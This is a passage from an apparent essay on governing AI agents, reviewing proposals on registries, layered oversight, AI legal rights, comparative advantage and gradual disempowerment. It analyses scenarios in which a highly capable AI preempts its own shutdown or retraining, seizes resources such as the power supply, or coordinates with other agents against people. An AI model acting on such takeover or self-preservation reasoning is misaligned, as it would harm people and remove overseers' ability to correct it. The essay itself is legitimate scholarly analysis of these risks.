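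Baronchelli disagrees with Hobbes about both the danger and the remedy. Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is a handful of platforms that each govern their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Having several rulers is not enough to prevent abuse if each has complete power over its own territory. Baronchelli would instead give different powers to different institutions, as markets do. For instance, an exchange can run the trading while a regulator investigates abuse and a court hears complaints.

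This suggests that a commons needs only a fairly small central authority. Members would still write the rules and decide whether somebody had broken them. A separate registry would record which operator is responsible for each agent, which communities had expelled that operator, and why. Other communities would decide for themselves whether to expel the operator, because an automatic ban everywhere could exclude an innocent person from every community over one committee's mistake. Courts would collect money from operators who refused to pay, and a body independent of the community would hear appeals. This would deter less than a full central enforcer, since some communities would ignore the record. I expect most of the benefit to remain, because an operator could no longer escape its past by changing names.

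*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) favours oversight by several overlapping bodies but recognises that a system with no centre can be weak. Each body may leave a difficult case to the others, and a skilled agent could look for the most lenient one.

Some harms also have no offender to put in a registry. Baronchelli cites simulated markets in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. The programs' owners had authorized every sale, but nobody had chosen the overall price level. A list of banned operators doesn't help customers harmed this way, who need to reach someone who can change the market's terms. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) would keep common goals and acceptable risks under legitimate human authority for all such institutions, and calls for systematic comparisons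 of different arrangements. Until researchers make those comparisons, the choice between one strong enforcer and several weaker ones rests mostly on evidence from human institutions.

Even a democratic community can find it hard to control the people who run its software. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider describes this problem at Social.coop, a cooperative he belongs to, whose members govern their own server on the social network Mastodon. Its technical team is supposed to carry out members' decisions, but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. The team are volunteers on small stipends, so the members can't do much about it. Schneider proposes software that would hold the administrators' powers and carry out members' decisions automatically, though somebody would still have to maintain it.

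## Arguments about AI agents far beyond today's

Most of the proposed institutions depend on people being able to act against a badly behaved agent, for example by suspending its account or suing its operator. An agent far more capable than today's might be able to prevent both.

No experiment has tested self-governance with AI agents far more capable than today's. Researchers can put a strong model in a group with much weaker ones, which gives some idea of what a large gap in skill does. But they can stop the game at any time, and their software limits the possible moves, as when SovSim kept bosses from taking more than $30. An agent that could escape such limits would be too dangerous to test. If an agent that can't escape them behaves well, that is weak evidence of how it would behave without them, because it may behave well only while it has no alternative.

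The dispute therefore rests on mostly informal argument. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found almost no game theory about dealings between people and AI of this kind. It names one notable exception, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher.

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. They class today's AI as low-power, meaning that people can reliably control it, while a high-power system is one that people could not resist. Their argument covers the wide range in between. Skill alone does not make an agent high-power, since an agent that outdid every person at every task might still need people to keep its computers running.

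### Law that the strong also need

In a blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant looks for a place with good opportunities and protection from theft and violence, and cares much less whether the locals share his values. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson expects the two to trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be more like retirees abroad, with few skills to offer but some savings. He thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves.

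The post doesn't explain why robots would do that, but a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, offers a reason. In a group where nobody is stronger than all the others combined, law works like a promise by everyone to side with the victim. An agent that wants to rob people must recruit members who hold most of the group's power before anyone reports the plot. Everyone it approaches risks punishment for keeping quiet, and the plot becomes easier to notice as it grows.

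A successful robbery would also set a precedent. Suppose ten equally strong AI agents own 9 units of wealth each, and all the people together own 10. If the agents rob the people and split the proceeds equally, each agent gains 1 unit. Each then owns 10, and would lose all of it if it were robbed later. Ignoring what an agent might gain from later robberies, joining the first is worthwhile only if the agent thinks its chance of being robbed later is below 1 in 10. If the agents think the chance is higher, people could be safe even if they were as weak as the creatures Hume imagined, because the agents would leave them alone to protect themselves.

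This protection fails if one agent, or a bloc that acts as one, outweighs everybody else, or if there is an obvious line where the law could stop applying. If all ten agents expect only humans to be robbed, each can consider its own risk close to zero. They could then keep the law among themselves and exclude people. The reply therefore recommends a world with many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, trade and friendship between humans and robots, and one set of laws for everyone.

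Hanson's comparison with retirees is weak here because no AI agent expects to become human, while workers who respect pensions expect to grow old themselves and many of them have elderly parents.

### A game in which trade beats conflict

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A system that foresees this has reason to act first. They model the result as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", where an attack is an attempt to disempower the other side for good:

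| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

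A legal right not to be deleted might not help either, because it would work only with some payoffs. If a one-sided attack on the AI is worth 5,000 to people, they could give up 1,500 of that to treat an obedient AI less harshly. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, and people would keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. But if the attack were worth only 3,999, the AI would still need at least 1,000 to make obeying as good as fighting. People would then keep at most 2,999, so they would no longer want the arrangement. The AI might also doubt that people would keep honoring such a right.

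The two sides can't rely on a contract not to attack, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. They can still make ordinary contracts, such as one trading computing power for a vaccine. In the model, every small trade earns each side 3, and they can keep trading until one side attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, all of which companies already have.

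These rights would also make graduated sanctions possible, because an AI with property and a business has something to lose.

The figure of 1,667 rounds ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but that is wrong for an impatient player. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future trade is worth at most 30, however long it lasts. Trade beats 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994.

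Whether that is realistic depends on how long a round lasts. If the two sides trade once a year, they must be almost perfectly patient and nearly certain that the trade will continue. If they trade daily, they only need to value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's, but trade must then yield more than a fifth of the value of the prize every year. An AI that doesn't age might be very patient and accept smaller gains from trade, unless it expects people to switch it off soon.

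The model also assumes that the winner of an attack gains nothing afterward. An AI that won could presumably keep working with everything it had seized, so the 3 per round should include only what trade with people adds to what the AI could produce alone.

Even with contract rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If peace is worth 6,000 in total to each side, keeping it is the better choice only if the chance that the other side attacks is below one half. If peace is worth 10,000, that chance can be as high as five in six. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AI is still weak, because people give something up by doing so, which makes it a believable sign that they intend to cooperate.

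They cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. None of this evidence involves a party far more capable than the other.

A two-player model leaves out conflicts of interest within each side, as one of their own historical examples shows. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, and foreigners became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The country lost trade, but the Inquisition kept the assets. With many AI agents, peace with people would be a kind of commons. All the agents would share the gains from peace, but one agent could profit from a seizure that ended it for the others.

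### What people could still sell

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the case for peace through trade fails if people have nothing to offer. They think it may take much longer to reach that point than many expect, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. In their example, Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because she can earn $500 from legal work in the half hour she saves.

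An AI can copy itself, so it may never be short of time, but it could be short of computer chips. Suppose one hour on a chip can either produce research worth $1,000 or control a robot that makes ten repairs. Each repair costs the AI $100 in lost research, so it would pay a person up to $100 to make one. Suppose also that a person makes one repair an hour and needs $5 an hour to live on. With invented numbers, the most the AI would pay changes as follows:

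| Case | Research per chip-hour | Repairs per chip-hour | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| AI becomes 10 times better at research | $10,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| AI becomes 10 times better at both | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| AI becomes 100 times better at repairs | $1,000 | 1,000 | $1 |
| Chips become plentiful, so extra research is worth less | $30 | 10 | $3 |

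In the last two cases both sides still gain from trade, but the person can't live on the wage. Salib and Goldstein write that a more powerful AI will generally have more to gain from bargains with people. The table shows that this depends on what the AI gets better at.

Rich AI agents might also raise the cost of living by outbidding people for the energy and land they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related scenario, in which AI displaces people from viable jobs until they can't afford basic necessities.

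Comparative advantage explains why trading can be better than not trading, but a strong agent could also steal. Suppose the AI pays a worker $60 for an hour-long repair that saves it $100, for a gain of $40. If the worker's land and electricity would be worth $70 an hour to the AI, it would profit more by seizing them than by hiring the worker, unless law or resistance made seizure cost at least $30 an hour. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI whose main shortage was energy would have strong reason to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

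### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their influence without any theft or violence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through current trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in AI or any hostile system. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour and consent, and AI could gradually remove that need.

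A government that relies on taxes on wages has reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. It also can't carry out orders that its officials and soldiers refuse to obey. If AI agents produced most of the income and did most of the official work, the government could neglect its citizens and lose little. Farmers at the tail of a canal are in a similar position once a concrete dam replaces the one they used to repair, because their labor is no longer needed.

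Members of a commons could lose their influence without anyone breaking a rule, which makes the loss harder to prevent than an attack. They could keep all their votes while agents took over the monitoring, repairs and record-keeping. Their threats to stop work would then have no effect. The legal protections Hanson relies on would not help much either, since people can spend or sell everything they own even when the courts protect their property perfectly.

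The main 2026 reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI development depends on the society it would disrupt, so mass unemployment or a political revolt might halt it while governments and companies still needed people. But an interruption would protect people only if they used the time to secure their position, and a slow loss of influence may never produce a crisis sharp enough to interrupt development.

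### Institutions between capability and power

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think both AI companies and some of their strongest critics are too quick to infer power from capability. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

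On this view, a community can limit what a brilliant agent may do even if it can't limit the agent's intelligence. The agent can use only the accounts, money and machines that somebody lets it use. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A community might keep a backup of its archive, or make sure its members could run the canal by hand for a season. Such precautions reduce the damage from a breach that nobody prevented or punished.

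But they don't want to preserve every obstacle, and they ask how to make drug testing faster so that patients benefit sooner. This creates a tension, because people can't withhold an approval that an agent no longer needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the deeper objection that institutions can restrain AI on people's behalf only while those institutions still answer to people.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an earlier essay by two of the same researchers, predicted that people and organisations would mostly stay in control and that more and more jobs would consist of controlling AI. It dismissed superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and deliberately limited its scope to the advanced AI it described. The essay gives reasons to doubt that an overwhelmingly powerful agent will arrive suddenly, but much less guidance on how to live with one.

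### Where the sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about how long capable agents will need people. Agents may need human labour, but even an agent that needs nothing from people may want to avoid a war. Salib and Goldstein give an example where war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to get 40% of the original resources from war, so both prefer a deal that gives them more. If the AI were 95% likely to win, it would expect 76% and people 4%. Both would still gain from a deal, but people could get at most 24%. If the AI could win at no cost, there would be no deal that both sides prefer to war.

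Even a good deal between people and AI may not last if the AI is growing stronger. People may expect it to demand better terms later, which gives them a reason to attack while they still can.

The sides also disagree about whether AI agents would act as rivals or as one bloc. Salib and Goldstein treat them as one player, and note that copies with the same goals could act as a single decision-maker. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes a protection that depends on having many independent agents. Today's copies of a model often make the same choices, as they did on the crowded road, but organising a seizure together would take much more than that.

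To prevent such a bloc, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems broad privacy and the rights to copy themselves freely and to improve themselves. These limits make sense if agents might combine against people. But separate laws for humans and AI also draw a clear line between the two groups, which could make people an easy target. No arrangement fully avoids both dangers, and which is worse depends on how easily the agents can coordinate.

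Another question is whether agents would value the rules for their own sake. Hanson wants to make robots' values nearly irrelevant, but his argument depends on robots respecting property even when they would gain by taking it. For an agent stronger than everyone else combined, respect for law is itself a value, since nobody could enforce the law against it. A commenter on Hanson's post asked why engineers who could build robots to value obedience couldn't give them other values too.

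We can't tell from human history how much law depends on such values, because nearly everyone who has lived under law has had some empathy. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* looks at how societies treat groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as hated minorities. Its author's impression is that these groups suffer badly, but usually less than they would without law. Salib and Goldstein rely on outside penalties, and contrast this with a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to want to obey the law. The two approaches could work together, but only the training would still restrain an agent that no one could penalize.

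Finally, the outcome depends on whether weaker members can have capable agents of their own. If they can, a very powerful agent would again face something close to equals, and many of the older ways of keeping order could work. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes this more plausible. The agents would have to be loyal to the people they served, and people might not notice if they weren't, just as the employees in Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. Equal skill would also not guarantee equal power, since a village might run one copy of the best model while its neighbour runs ten thousand.
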